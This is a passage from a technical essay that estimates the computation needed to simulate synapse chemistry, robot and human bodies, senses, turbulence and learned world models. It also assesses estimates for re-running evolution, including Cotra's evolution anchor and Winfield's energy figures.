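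Learning is a harder case because its chemistry involves small numbers and has lasting effects. At rest, the concentration of free calcium in a neuron is about 100 nanomoles per litre. In a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres, this comes to six ions. Calcium that enters during activity sets off the reactions that strengthen or weaken a synapse, and these reactions respond to calcium in a strongly nonlinear way. For a nonlinear response $f$ to a varying number $X$, the average response generally differs from the response to the average:

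$$\overline{f(X)} \neq f(\overline{X}).$$

Suppose a reaction starts only when at least 12 ions are present, a threshold invented for this example. An equation that tracks only the average number, six, predicts that the reaction never starts. But if the number varies randomly around six, it reaches 12 or more about 2% of the time. An averaged model can therefore miss a change that then lasts for years.

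Some molecules also stay altered after the calcium has gone. An enzyme called CaMKII can remain active for a while after a strong signal, so two synapses of the same size and strength may respond differently to the next signal. A copy that left out these states could reproduce a brain's activity for a few seconds and still learn the wrong things.

Tracking a synapse's chemical state requires far less computation than tracking its molecules. If 20 variables per synapse were enough, with 100 updates per second and 10 FLOP per update, $10^{15}$ synapses would need $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, twice the roadmap's corrected total for a spiking network. Nobody knows whether 20 variables are enough, or which 20 to track. Molecular simulations of single spines could help to find out, if experiments supplied the reaction rates.

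A few scientists think that even simulating a neuron's atoms would not be enough. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum processes in microtubules, part of the neuron's internal skeleton, are essential to consciousness. In 2000, Max Tegmark calculated that such quantum states would break down within $10^{-13}$ seconds, far too quickly to influence a spike. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions, but most physicists and neuroscientists reject the proposal, and no experiment has shown that the brain computes this way.

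## Robots and human bodies in simulated physics

A simulation of a neuron's atoms needs time steps of about a femtosecond. A robot simulation can use time steps of 5 milliseconds, five trillion times longer, because it treats each part of the robot as a solid that never bends. Engineers train robots in these rigid-body simulations, and they would also be the simplest way to give a copied brain a body.

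### One step of a rigid-body simulation

A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways in which it can move. A humanoid with 29 joints has 35, because its trunk can also move in three directions and turn about three axes. One equation covers all of them:

$$M(q)\,\dot v = \tau - c(q,v) + J^{\top} f.$$

Here $q$ holds the robot's position and joint angles, $v$ their velocities and $\tau$ the torques from the motors. The matrix $M$ describes how hard each joint is to accelerate, including the effect of one joint on another, since swinging an upper arm drags the forearm along. Gravity and effects such as centrifugal force go into $c$. The contact forces are $f$, and $J^{\top}$ converts them into torques at the joints. At each time step, the program does the following:

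1. It works out where every part of the robot is, starting from the trunk. This work grows in proportion to the number of joints.
2. It calculates $M$ and $c$. With $n$ degrees of freedom, $M$ has up to $n^2$ entries.
3. It looks for collisions. Fifty shapes form 1,225 pairs, so the program first puts a box around each shape and discards the pairs whose boxes don't overlap. It then calculates exact distances for the remaining pairs, which is quick for spheres and slow for detailed meshes.
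4. It solves for the contact forces $f$.
5. It calculates the acceleration $\dot v$, adds $dt \cdot \dot v$ to the velocities, and uses the new velocities to move the joints.

The fourth step is usually the hardest. A floor can push a foot but cannot pull it, so the gap between them and the force must satisfy

$$\text{gap} \geq 0, \quad f \geq 0, \quad \text{gap} \times f = 0.$$

The program has to compute which contacts will hold, slide or open, and each one affects the others through the body. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that the equations change form whenever a contact begins or ends. For a rigid rod sliding on rough ground, the equations sometimes have no solution and sometimes more than one. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator from Google DeepMind, avoids this by letting shapes overlap slightly. Finding the forces then becomes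 a smooth optimization problem, which the program solves in several rounds.

For a body with $n$ degrees of freedom and $m$ constraints from contacts and joint limits, one common method needs about $mn^2 + n^3/3$ multiplications per round. In one speed test in *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), the program reserves space for 48 contacts and 300 constraints for each Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. With 300 constraints and 35 degrees of freedom, each round would take about 380,000 multiplications and as many additions. Ten rounds per step and 200 steps per simulated second would take $1.5 \times 10^9$ FLOP per simulated second, a ten-thousandth of the estimate for OpenWorm's particle-based worm.

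By this formula, doubling the number of contacts roughly doubles the work, and doubling the degrees of freedom multiplies it by four to eight. MuJoCo's documentation lists connected mechanisms with more than about 60 degrees of freedom as a weakness of its newest version for graphics processors. A room full of separate objects is easier to simulate, because the program can leave out objects that are lying still. Two robot arms and the eight objects they are moving have 64 active degrees of freedom in total, however many other objects are lying still in the room.

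### Thirteen thousand years with a cube

In 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so an artificial neural network only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube. The network learned this entirely in the physics simulator MuJoCo (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). It received a reward of 5 for each goal it reached and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The simulated cube had 26 rigid pieces and 66 degrees of freedom.

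Training accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. It used 64 graphics processors for learning and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, mainly for simulation. If training lasted six months, the machines together simulated experience 26,000 times faster than real time. Divided among their 29,440 cores, that is roughly real-time speed per core, so the overall speed came from simulating many hands at once.

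OpenAI did not publish the cost, but at two cents per core-hour and two dollars per GPU-hour, six months would come to about $3 million. The hand solved a fully scrambled cube in about 20% of attempts, and in 60% when the cube needed only 15 turns.

### Many worlds or one fast world

Newer simulators run thousands of worlds, each a copy of a robot and its surroundings, on a single graphics processor. The table gives some published speeds.

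| Program and task | Steps per second, all worlds together | What one step includes |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab, arm lifts an object, 8 graphics processors | over 900,000 | Physics, control and learning |
| Isaac Lab, arm opens a drawer, 8 graphics processors | over 1.6 million | Physics, control and learning |
| MJX, Unitree G1 with very simple collision shapes | 340,000 | Physics and control |
| MuJoCo Warp, simple humanoid | about 3 million | Physics only |
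| Genesis, arm mostly at rest | 43 million | Physics only |

The Isaac Lab figures, from *Isaac Lab* (2025), are for 16,384 worlds. If that is the total for all eight processors, each world advances 55 steps per second in the lifting task and 98 in the drawer task. If each step simulates a sixtieth of a second, a common choice, each world runs at about 0.9 times real-time speed in the lifting task and 1.6 times in the drawer task.

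MuJoCo's documentation reports 3 million steps per second for a humanoid in MuJoCo Warp, which NVIDIA and Google DeepMind develop for NVIDIA's graphics processors. At 5 milliseconds per step, that is 15,000 times real time. Simulating 13,000 years at that rate would take 7,600 hours and cost about $19,000 if a suitable processor rents for $2.50 an hour. This estimate excludes the cost of learning, and a humanoid is easier to simulate than a hand holding a cube, but simulated rigid-body experience has clearly become much cheaper since 2019.

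A robot's controller can learn from thousands of simulated worlds at once because the training program averages the updates from all of them into one set of weights. But if a thousand copies of a simulated brain each lived for a week, their synapses would change in different ways, and there is no known method for merging them into one brain with a thousand weeks of experience. Giving one simulated brain that much experience therefore requires a single world that runs fast.

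MuJoCo's documentation recommends running the simulator on a CPU rather than a GPU when the time taken by each step matters. One fast CPU core can simulate a simple humanoid at perhaps 10,000 steps per second, or 50 times real time with 5-millisecond steps. At that rate, simulating the body for twenty years of life takes about five months. A human-scale brain simulation would be far slower.

### Disputed speeds

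Genesis is an open-source simulator released in December 2024. Its developers claimed that it simulated a robot arm at 43 million steps per second on one RTX 4090, 430,000 times faster than real time. This was the total for 30,000 simulations running in parallel, so each one ran about 14 times faster than real time. The arm also stood still for most of the test. Stone Tao, who works on the rival simulator ManiSkill, repeated the test with moving arms and objects to grasp, and found Genesis slower than existing simulators.

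The developers confirmed that the figure came from a static scene and published a fuller comparison. A static arm is a poor test for any simulator because its contacts hardly change, so the program can find the forces quickly. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators for robot learning, repeats a claim, apparently from the developers' own tests, that Genesis is 2.7 to 11.8 times faster than Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA program.

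Some of NVIDIA's figures should also be compared with caution. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* announces version 1.0 of Newton, an open-source simulator that can use MuJoCo Warp for its rigid bodies. It reports that MuJoCo Warp runs 252 times as fast as MJX, an older version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, for walking and 475 times as fast for handling objects. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* reports factors of 152 and 313 for the test version, on a different graphics card.

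The reported speedups of MuJoCo Warp over MJX, including the factor of 252, probably reflect a slow MJX baseline. In *LocoMuJoCo*, MJX reached 340,000 steps per second with suitable settings and simple collision shapes. A program 252 times faster would run at 86 million steps per second, nearly thirty times the speed that MuJoCo's documentation gives for MuJoCo Warp. MuJoCo Warp's advantage may be real for complicated scenes, where MJX slows down badly, but it must be far smaller for a simple humanoid.

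### Muscles, skin and senses

A rigid skeleton may be enough for a first simulation of a human body, although real bodies aren't rigid. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which lets a copied brain function and act, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They mention a model with 200 bones and over 300 degrees of freedom that ran on an ordinary workstation in 2004. By the formula above, simulating such a skeleton with 300 constraints takes about $10^{11}$ FLOP per simulated second.

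Muscles change shape as they contract and press on each other. The roadmap's estimate for them comes from a 2005 simulation of 30 arm muscles, which divided the tissue into a million tetrahedra. One frame took 240 seconds on a processor that performed a few billion FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied by 20 to cover the body's roughly 600 muscles and arrived at about 100 TFLOP/s, or $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. At 30 frames per second, the calculation is

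$$240\ \text{s} \times 20 \times 30\ \text{frames/s} \times (1\text{ to }3) \times 10^9\ \text{FLOP/s} \approx (1.4\text{ to }4.3) \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

The printed figure is therefore at the low end. A few modern graphics cards nominally have this capacity. However, stiff tissue may need many more than 30 updates per second, which would raise the total.

The roadmap's total for the senses is several hundred TFLOP/s, but it should be closer to a thousand. Vision accounts for most of it, since images that a viewer could not tell from reality take 518 to 1,037 TFLOP/s. Simulating every sound wave in a room two metres on each side takes up to 16 TFLOP/s. Balance takes very little computation because it depends mainly on gravity and the movement of fluid in the inner ear.

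*Isaac Lab* reports that when simulated robots learn from cameras, rendering the images typically takes more computation than the physics. With the simulator's most realistic camera, a graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory could handle at most 48 views at once. Simpler cameras allow several thousand, and some of the robots learn from pictures only 64 pixels wide.

The roadmap gives no separate total for touch, which could need more computation than vision. Realistic touch may need updates in the kilohertz range, according to the roadmap. Human skin covers about 1.8 square metres, so a mesh with one point every two millimetres would have 450,000 points. Cloth is a rough comparison because it is also a thin sheet that stretches and folds. *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (2025) measured 26.6 milliseconds per step for a cloth with 40,000 points in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's general robot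 simulator. If the time grows in proportion to the number of points, skin would take about 0.3 seconds per step, and simulating one second of touch in a thousand steps would take about five minutes.

Running in real time would therefore take about 300 graphics cards. If each has the nominal speed of an RTX 4090, that is $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, more than twenty times the roadmap's figures for muscles and senses together. The program could reduce this by using a coarse mesh for skin that touches only air or clothing, which is most of it at any moment. The algorithm also matters, since the benchmark's own simulator was 65 times faster than MuJoCo on a cloth with 20,000 points. Newton can instead estimate how pressure spreads over the area where two objects meet, without deforming a mesh of skin. NVIDIA wants to use this method for robots with a sense of touch.

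### Why turbulence takes so much computation

Moving air and water are harder still, because large eddies break up into smaller ones and a complete simulation has to include them all. The Reynolds number measures how turbulent a flow is likely to be:

$$Re = \frac{UL}{\nu},$$

where $U$ is the speed of the flow, $L$ the size of the object that disturbs it and $\nu$ the fluid's viscosity divided by its density.

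The largest eddies are about as big as the object. Each kilogram of fluid passes energy down to smaller eddies at a rate $\varepsilon$ of about $U^3/L$, until viscosity turns the motion into heat. In 1941 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed that the size $\eta$ of the smallest eddies depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$. Only one combination of the two has the units of a length:

$$\eta = \left(\frac{\nu^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/4}, \quad \text{so that} \quad \frac{L}{\eta} = Re^{3/4}.$$

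A grid that resolves the smallest eddies needs $Re^{3/4}$ cells in each direction, or $Re^{9/4}$ in three dimensions. The time step also has to shrink with the cells, because the fluid should not cross more than one cell per step. In the time that the flow takes to travel the distance $L$, it crosses $Re^{3/4}$ cells, so the program needs at least that many steps. The total number of cell updates is

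$$Re^{9/4} \times Re^{3/4} = Re^3.$$

For a person half a metre wide walking at 1.4 metres per second, the Reynolds number in air is about 47,000, and the smallest eddies are about 0.16 millimetres across. Simulating 0.36 seconds of this air in a half-metre cube takes $10^{14}$ cell updates. Assuming a plausible 1,000 FLOP per update, the cube requires $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per simulated second. A room of 40 cubic metres at the same resolution would require $10^{20}$. If the person walks twice as fast, the computation per simulated second grows sixteenfold.

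Water takes more computation to simulate than air because its kinematic viscosity $\nu$ is about fifteen times smaller. For a swimmer one metre long moving at one metre per second, the Reynolds number is a million. Simulating one second takes $10^{21}$ FLOP, or nearly ten minutes on El Capitan at full speed.

A copied brain hardly needs air simulated down to its smallest eddies. People feel a draught as an average over an area of skin and can't sense eddies a fraction of a millimetre wide. A formula for drag, as in the models of flying flies, is often good enough. Engineers also reduce computation by simulating only the large eddies and estimating the average effect of the small ones. Making the grid cells ten times wider leaves a thousandth as many cells and allows time steps ten times longer, which cuts the computation by a factor of 10,000. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a simulated environment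 only has to be plausible, and people overlook large errors. In one experiment they cite, viewers who weren't paying close attention accepted a 20% change in the length of an object.

The table compares these estimates with two for the brain. The lower brain figure comes from simple spiking neurons and event-driven synapses.

| What the program simulates | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|
| Rigid skeleton | $10^{11}$ |
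| Hearing, in a room of 8 cubic metres | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 600 soft muscles | $10^{14}$ |
| Photorealistic vision | $5 \times 10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Human brain, event-driven spiking network | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| All the skin, 1,000 updates per second | $2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Human brain, corrected spiking total from the roadmap | $10^{19}$ |
| Every eddy in a room | $10^{20}$ |

The roadmap concludes that the body and its surroundings need only a small fraction of the brain's computation. This holds if the brain needs $10^{19}$ FLOP/s and the simulation doesn't resolve turbulence. If a simpler brain model is enough, realistic vision and muscles could take about half as much computation as the brain, and detailed skin ten times more. A less convincing but adequate body, with a rigid skeleton and simple senses, needs far less computation than any of the brain models.

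### From simulation to the real robot

A simulation that takes little compute is useful for training a robot only if the skill still works in the real world. Simulated contacts are inaccurate even in simple scenes. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They did this 16 times on a real table and in 16 simulated worlds for each simulator. They calculated how far, on average, they would have to move each simulated cube to reproduce the real pattern. The two best simulators were off by 2.5 and 4.0 centimetres.

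Zhang and colleagues also found that some simulators gave different results from identical starting positions. Parallel threads can finish in a different order on each run, and because the computer rounds after each addition, adding the same numbers in a different order may give a slightly different sum. A collision can then amplify the difference. This matters little for training, where some variety is welcome, but it makes a failure harder to reproduce.

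When Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to OpenAI's real and simulated robot hands, the joints visibly moved differently. In the real hand, the finger joint nearer the palm bent before the one at the tip, whereas the simulated joints bent together. The team added tendons and pulleys to the model and adjusted its settings to match recordings. They also had to round the edges of the simulated cube's pieces, because perfectly square pieces jammed too easily.

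They dealt with the remaining errors by randomizing the physics. A controller trained with only one value of friction may fail if the real value is different, but one that has practised with a wide range of values has to find movements that work for all of them. OpenAI's program chose the ranges automatically:

1. It begins with a single simulated world whose settings match measurements of the real hand.
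2. It picks one setting, such as friction, and fixes it at the edge of its current range, while it draws the others at random from theirs.
3. It measures how often the controller succeeds over several trials.
4. If the controller does well, the program widens the range at that edge. If it does badly, the program narrows it.

The controller also has a memory, so it can adapt to a particular cube while handling it. If the cube slips more than expected, the controller can grip more firmly from then on. Akkaya and colleagues think this adaptation explains much of the method's success, and they report clear signs that the controller learns during a trial. The program also randomized geometry, gravity and motor delays, and added unpredictable forces to represent effects missing from the simulator.

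Randomization trains a controller in many simulations with varied physical properties, such as friction, instead of relying on one accurate simulation. This suits rigid-body simulators, which need little compute. It works well for four-legged walking, where a robot can recover from a small misstep, and robots such as ANYmal and Spot have walked reliably in the real world with controllers trained in Isaac Lab. It works less well when small errors matter or when the simulator lacks the relevant physics. For example, a robot can't learn to pour water in a simulator that doesn't model water, however much the friction varies.

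Cable handling is still difficult to transfer from simulation to real robots. According to NVIDIA, cables are among the hardest objects to simulate reliably, because they touch themselves and change shape depending on the force. Plugging in a connector requires both an accurate shape and realistic forces, which most simulators can't provide at the speed that training needs. Folding clothes, tying knots and cutting food raise similar problems. Even with a solid object, simulated fingers can sink into the surface, and the controller may learn to rely on a grip that real fingers cannot achieve. Abuelsamen found that researchers seldom report how much the fingers sink in, and never measure it in the simulated physics that produced the movement.

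Many researchers have turned to human demonstrations instead. Of the 34 papers from 2025 in Abuelsamen's survey, 22 trained robot hands mainly from demonstrations. A person guides the robot, or wears equipment that records the movement, and a neural network learns to imitate it. Demonstrations with real cloth and cables avoid the need to simulate them, but the amount of data is limited by how fast people can produce it. People could not feasibly demonstrate 13,000 years of practice, so the method depends on learning from far less experience.

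### Learned world models

A simulator can also learn its physics from video. A learned world model is a neural network that takes recent frames and an action and predicts the next frame. It needs no equations for cloth or water because it is trained on video of how they move. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, creates a scene from a written description and lets a user walk around in it at 24 frames per second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. When Google opened a version to subscribers in January 2026, it limited each visit to 60 seconds.

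Running such a model takes far more computation than a rigid-body simulation. A network with two billion weights that processes 256 patches of a picture four times per frame needs

$$2 \times (2 \times 10^9) \times 256 \times 4 \approx 4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP per frame},$$

or $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s at 20 frames per second. This is less than the roadmap's estimate for photorealistic vision, but tens of thousands of times more than a rigid humanoid needs. Dreamer 4, a 2025 model of the game Minecraft, runs in real time on one graphics processor. At $2.50 an hour for one such world, 13,000 years of experience would cost about $285 million, compared with $19,000 for the simple humanoid.

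Robots can plan with these models by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best. Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, predicts an abstract summary of the next picture instead of every pixel. It took 16 seconds to choose one action for a robot arm, while a comparison model that generated video took four minutes, so both are too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

Video models' predictions can also look right but be physically wrong. Kang and colleagues trained video models on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding balls. The models predicted motion accurately at speeds within the training range, but when a ball moved at a speed outside it, they tended to make the ball move like those in the training examples. In another 2025 test, Motamed and colleagues showed video models the beginning of recordings of real experiments with falling, flowing and colliding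 objects. The best model scored under 30%, where 100% means that the prediction was as close to the real video as a second recording of the same experiment. Newer models probably do better, but this can't be judged from the realism of their videos alone.

Long simulations also require memory. If a person puts a key in a drawer and returns a year later, the world model has to show the key still there, although it works from a limited stretch of recent video. A rigid-body simulator stores each object's position, orientation and velocity in 13 numbers, so the key stays in the drawer until something moves it. The state of 10,000 household objects takes up about half a megabyte.

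## Re-running evolution in a computer

The simulations described so far copy an animal, a cell or a machine that already exists. Programmers could instead try to evolve an intelligence. They would fill a simulated world with simple animals, test how well each one does, copy the best with random changes, and repeat. They would not need to know how intelligence works, since human intelligence evolved without anyone designing it. But the computer would have to simulate a brain, and perhaps a body and its surroundings, for every animal in every generation.

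### A billion years in one year

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to re-run evolution in one year. They start with the first nervous systems, because engineers already have electricity and don't need to evolve cell chemistry again. They count neurons because testing an animal's fitness probably means simulating how its brain develops and learns.

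1. The world has about $10^{19}$ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly $10^5$, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Another factor of ten covers all other animals and gives $10^{25}$ neurons. Human beings hardly matter here. Before agriculture there were fewer than ten million, with under $10^{18}$ neurons between them.
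3. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation has to run $10^9$ times faster than real time.

The required speed is therefore $10^{25} \times 10^9 = 10^{34}$ times the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Shulman and Bostrom take the figure for one neuron from the 2008 roadmap.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron in real time | FLOP/s for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons lumped together | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
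| Very simple neuron | $10^3$ | $10^{37}$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | $1.2 \times 10^6$ | $10^{40}$ |
| Many compartments | $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

The published range is $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from the paper's inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. It would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes of simulated time. Perhaps the saving from lumping neurons together was subtracted twice.

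The slip slightly affects their conclusion. They write that a century of hardware progress would not close the gap from the K computer's $10^{16}$ FLOP/s. At their rate of a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century would multiply computing speed by about $10^{15}$. That would almost reach the printed lower end but fall short of the corrected one by a factor of a thousand.

A one-year run also fails because simulation steps must be computed in sequence, a constraint that FLOP counts don't include. Fitting a billion years into one means running at $10^9$ times real-time speed, so each one-millisecond time step has to finish in a picosecond, in which light travels 0.3 millimetres. Processors can simulate the animals of one generation in parallel, but each generation has to wait for the one before. At 22.7 times real time, the record for the cortical microcircuit, a billion years of evolution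 would take 44 million years to simulate. Programmers would have to shorten the animals' lives or evolve far fewer generations.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology, or anchors, to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons:

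$$10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^4\ \text{FLOP/s each} \times 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The population figure comes from nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ nematodes are alive at any time. Seven billion humans at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each would add $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' $10^{25}$. But humans have been numerous only very recently, so Cotra treats the average ancestor as a worm. She rounds the time, 600 million years, to $10^{16}$ seconds. It is closer to $2 \times 10^{16}$, which would double the total, a trivial difference here.

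The estimate of $10^4$ FLOP/s per worm is far more debatable. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so this is roughly one operation per synapse per second. Simulating its 302 neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes about $4 \times 10^8$ FLOP/s, which would raise the anchor to $4 \times 10^{45}$.

One year at Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum of $10^{34}$ FLOP/s comes to $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because Shulman and Bostrom assume about thirty times as many neurons as Cotra but, at the low end of their range, about a thirtieth of the computation per neuron.

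### Fifty seconds of worms

The largest published estimate for training a single AI model is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The evolution anchor, $10^{41}$ FLOP, is 200 trillion times larger. At its nominal $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, Colossus would need about 30 trillion years to perform that many operations, over two thousand times the age of the universe.

By the same measure, the world's worms perform $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 50 seconds. Evolution could not produce the ability to write computer programs in that time. Cotra made this point about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, whose training used less computation than one second of evolution. She concluded that engineers can get useful abilities with far less computation than natural selection used. The comparison makes language models look somewhat more efficient than they are, because they learn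 from text written by people, who are themselves a product of evolution.

Cotra therefore meant the anchor as a loose upper limit, and gave it 10% of the weight in her forecast. She thought there was about a 10% chance that even $10^{41}$ FLOP would not be enough using the methods of 2020. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%.

She also listed reasons to lower the estimate, such as smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but left it unchanged, partly because she might have missed some of evolution's computation. For example, simulating the DNA of early animals with hardly any neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

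### The missing world

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation of evolution needs a world as well as brains, because a brain's activity depends on what the animal senses. Similarly, training the Go program AlphaGo required a computer to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be. His examples range from the game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP/s, to a whole planet with an atmosphere.

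*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates that running Minecraft for a billion years would take $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and that running a 2002 model of the atmosphere would take $4 \times 10^{29}$. Both are negligible next to $10^{41}$. But one Minecraft world could not hold $10^{21}$ animals, and a weather model does not represent anything as small as a worm. The cost depends mainly on whether the animals share a world or each need a separate area simulated in detail.

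A commenter in the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* worked out the shared case. The brains take $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, so another $4 \times 10^{24}$ for the environment would barely change the total. The Earth's surface is $5 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, so the environment would get nearly $10^{12}$ FLOP/s for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, about as much as a good graphics card provides.

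That is enough for a landscape in a video game, but each square would also hold 200 million worms. If the program divided the top ten centimetres of soil into cells one millimetre wide, each square would contain $10^{10}$ cells, and each cell would get 100 FLOP per second. At 1,000 FLOP per update, the program could update each cell once every ten seconds. A worm would be about as long as one cell, and it could not bend, push against the soil or follow a smell.

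The table shows the computation needed if every worm gets its own body or world. The two worm bodies are BAAIWorm's and OpenWorm's, and the table uses the estimates given earlier for each.

| What each worm gets besides its brain | How realistic it is | FLOP/s per worm | Total over evolution, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of a ten-metre square | Video-game landscape, worms too small to simulate | $4 \times 10^3$ | $1.4 \times 10^{41}$ |
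| A body made of a soft mesh | Body bends, a formula replaces the water | $10^9$ | $10^{46}$ |
| A small graphics card | A simple private game world | $10^{11}$ | $10^{48}$ |
| A body made of particles | Includes the fluid inside the worm | $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{50}$ |

Even the soft mesh, which has no soil or other animals, multiplies the anchor by 100,000. The commenter, who also supplied the graphics-card example, doubts that the worms matter much and would simulate detailed worlds only for human-sized creatures. The original allowance would cover $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s for each of ten billion such creatures, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

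The most extreme approach is to simulate individual atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger's figure of $10^{60}$ FLOP, which assumes one operation per atom per second. Molecular dynamics needs around $10^{15}$ steps per second and perhaps 1,000 operations per atom per step, so a more realistic total would be $10^{78}$ FLOP.

### Whether a crude world would do

Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that their range leaves out bodies and surroundings. They argue that a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could select directly for abstract reasoning instead of the fast reflexes or sharp eyesight that nature often favors. A short test might also measure a creature's ability, so the program would not have to simulate its whole life.

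Cotra addresses this problem in another part of her report, which a commenter quotes. If a system works only with text, code, images or video, its environment takes almost no computation. For programs that play video games, the player and the game take roughly similar amounts. She thinks it likely, though not certain, that the player will account for most of the computation even in richer worlds.

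These are good reasons to think that somebody could evolve an intelligence for less than the totals in the table. They are weaker support for treating $10^{41}$ as an upper limit. The anchor is persuasive because we know evolution worked once, in the world as it was. Programmers who replace that world with a crude one are guessing which features of nature evolution didn't need. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to find the simplest adequate environment and gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they could not say how much detail, space or time one could safely remove.

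The savings from better selection could nonetheless be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which nature wastes effort, if the aim is intelligence:

- Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. A bigger brain uses energy and takes longer to mature, so cleverness often doesn't pay, least of all where animals die young.
- Much selection goes into unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems.
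- The same lethal mutations keep occurring, generation after generation.
- Populations can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could notice this and change the test.

Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no basis for choosing between these. Cutting the population from $10^{21}$ to a billion would reduce it by 12, more than offsetting the computation needed for the private game worlds, if the search could work with so much less variety. Including the missing environment may add seven orders of magnitude and better selection may remove ten, but nobody can estimate either with any confidence.

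### What it would cost in energy

The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, approached the question through electricity. If testing one creature takes energy $e$, then evolving a population of $p$ creatures for $g$ generations takes

$$E = g \, p \, e.$$

Winfield estimates that a simulated robot with a network the size of a worm's uses 9 joules per hour, about 2,000 times as much as a real animal of that size. A human has $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ times the neural complexity, counting synapses, and takes longer to test. He arrives at $10^{17}$ joules, or 0.1 exajoules, for one creature of human complexity. He multiplies this by a million for generations, populations, species and failed attempts. The total is 100,000 exajoules, nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 exajoules a year.

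Winfield's figure of $10^{17}$ joules for one creature is defensible. Scaling up his estimate for a worm gives between $9 \times 10^{10}$ and $9 \times 10^{12}$ joules per hour of life, so $10^{17}$ joules would cover between 1.3 and 130 years. An H100 processor draws about 700 watts at a nominal $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, or $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. At that efficiency, simulating twenty years of a brain that needs $10^{19}$ FLOP/s would take $4 \times 10^{15}$ joules. If the program used only 1% of the chips' capacity, as CerebroSim did, it would take four times Winfield's figure. The spiking model that needs the least computation, $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, would take about 100,000 times less energy than he assumes if it used the chips fully.

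The factor of a million is the weak part of Winfield's estimate, and he himself calls it very optimistic. It would cover 1,000 creatures for 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years of human evolution, with one species and no failed runs. On the other hand, he uses the human figure for every creature, although nearly all of our ancestors had tiny brains.

Winfield's own figures for nature suggest a much higher total. As a lower bound, he estimates that seven ancestral species, from single cells to early hominids, used about 8,000 exajoules of food energy over 3.5 billion years. If simulating an animal takes 2,000 times as much energy as the animal itself uses, re-running even that minimum would take 16 million exajoules, or about 30,000 years of human energy use. Running Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP on H100s would take 130 million years of human energy use. Winfield's argument is a sound warning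 against brute force, but the 200-year figure could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

Energy can also limit how much computation nature could have done. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by Ege Erdil, who starts with the $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules that the Earth receives from the Sun each year and applies Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. After large deductions for inefficiency and for sunlight that played no part in evolution, Erdil gets $10^{45}$ FLOP over a billion years.

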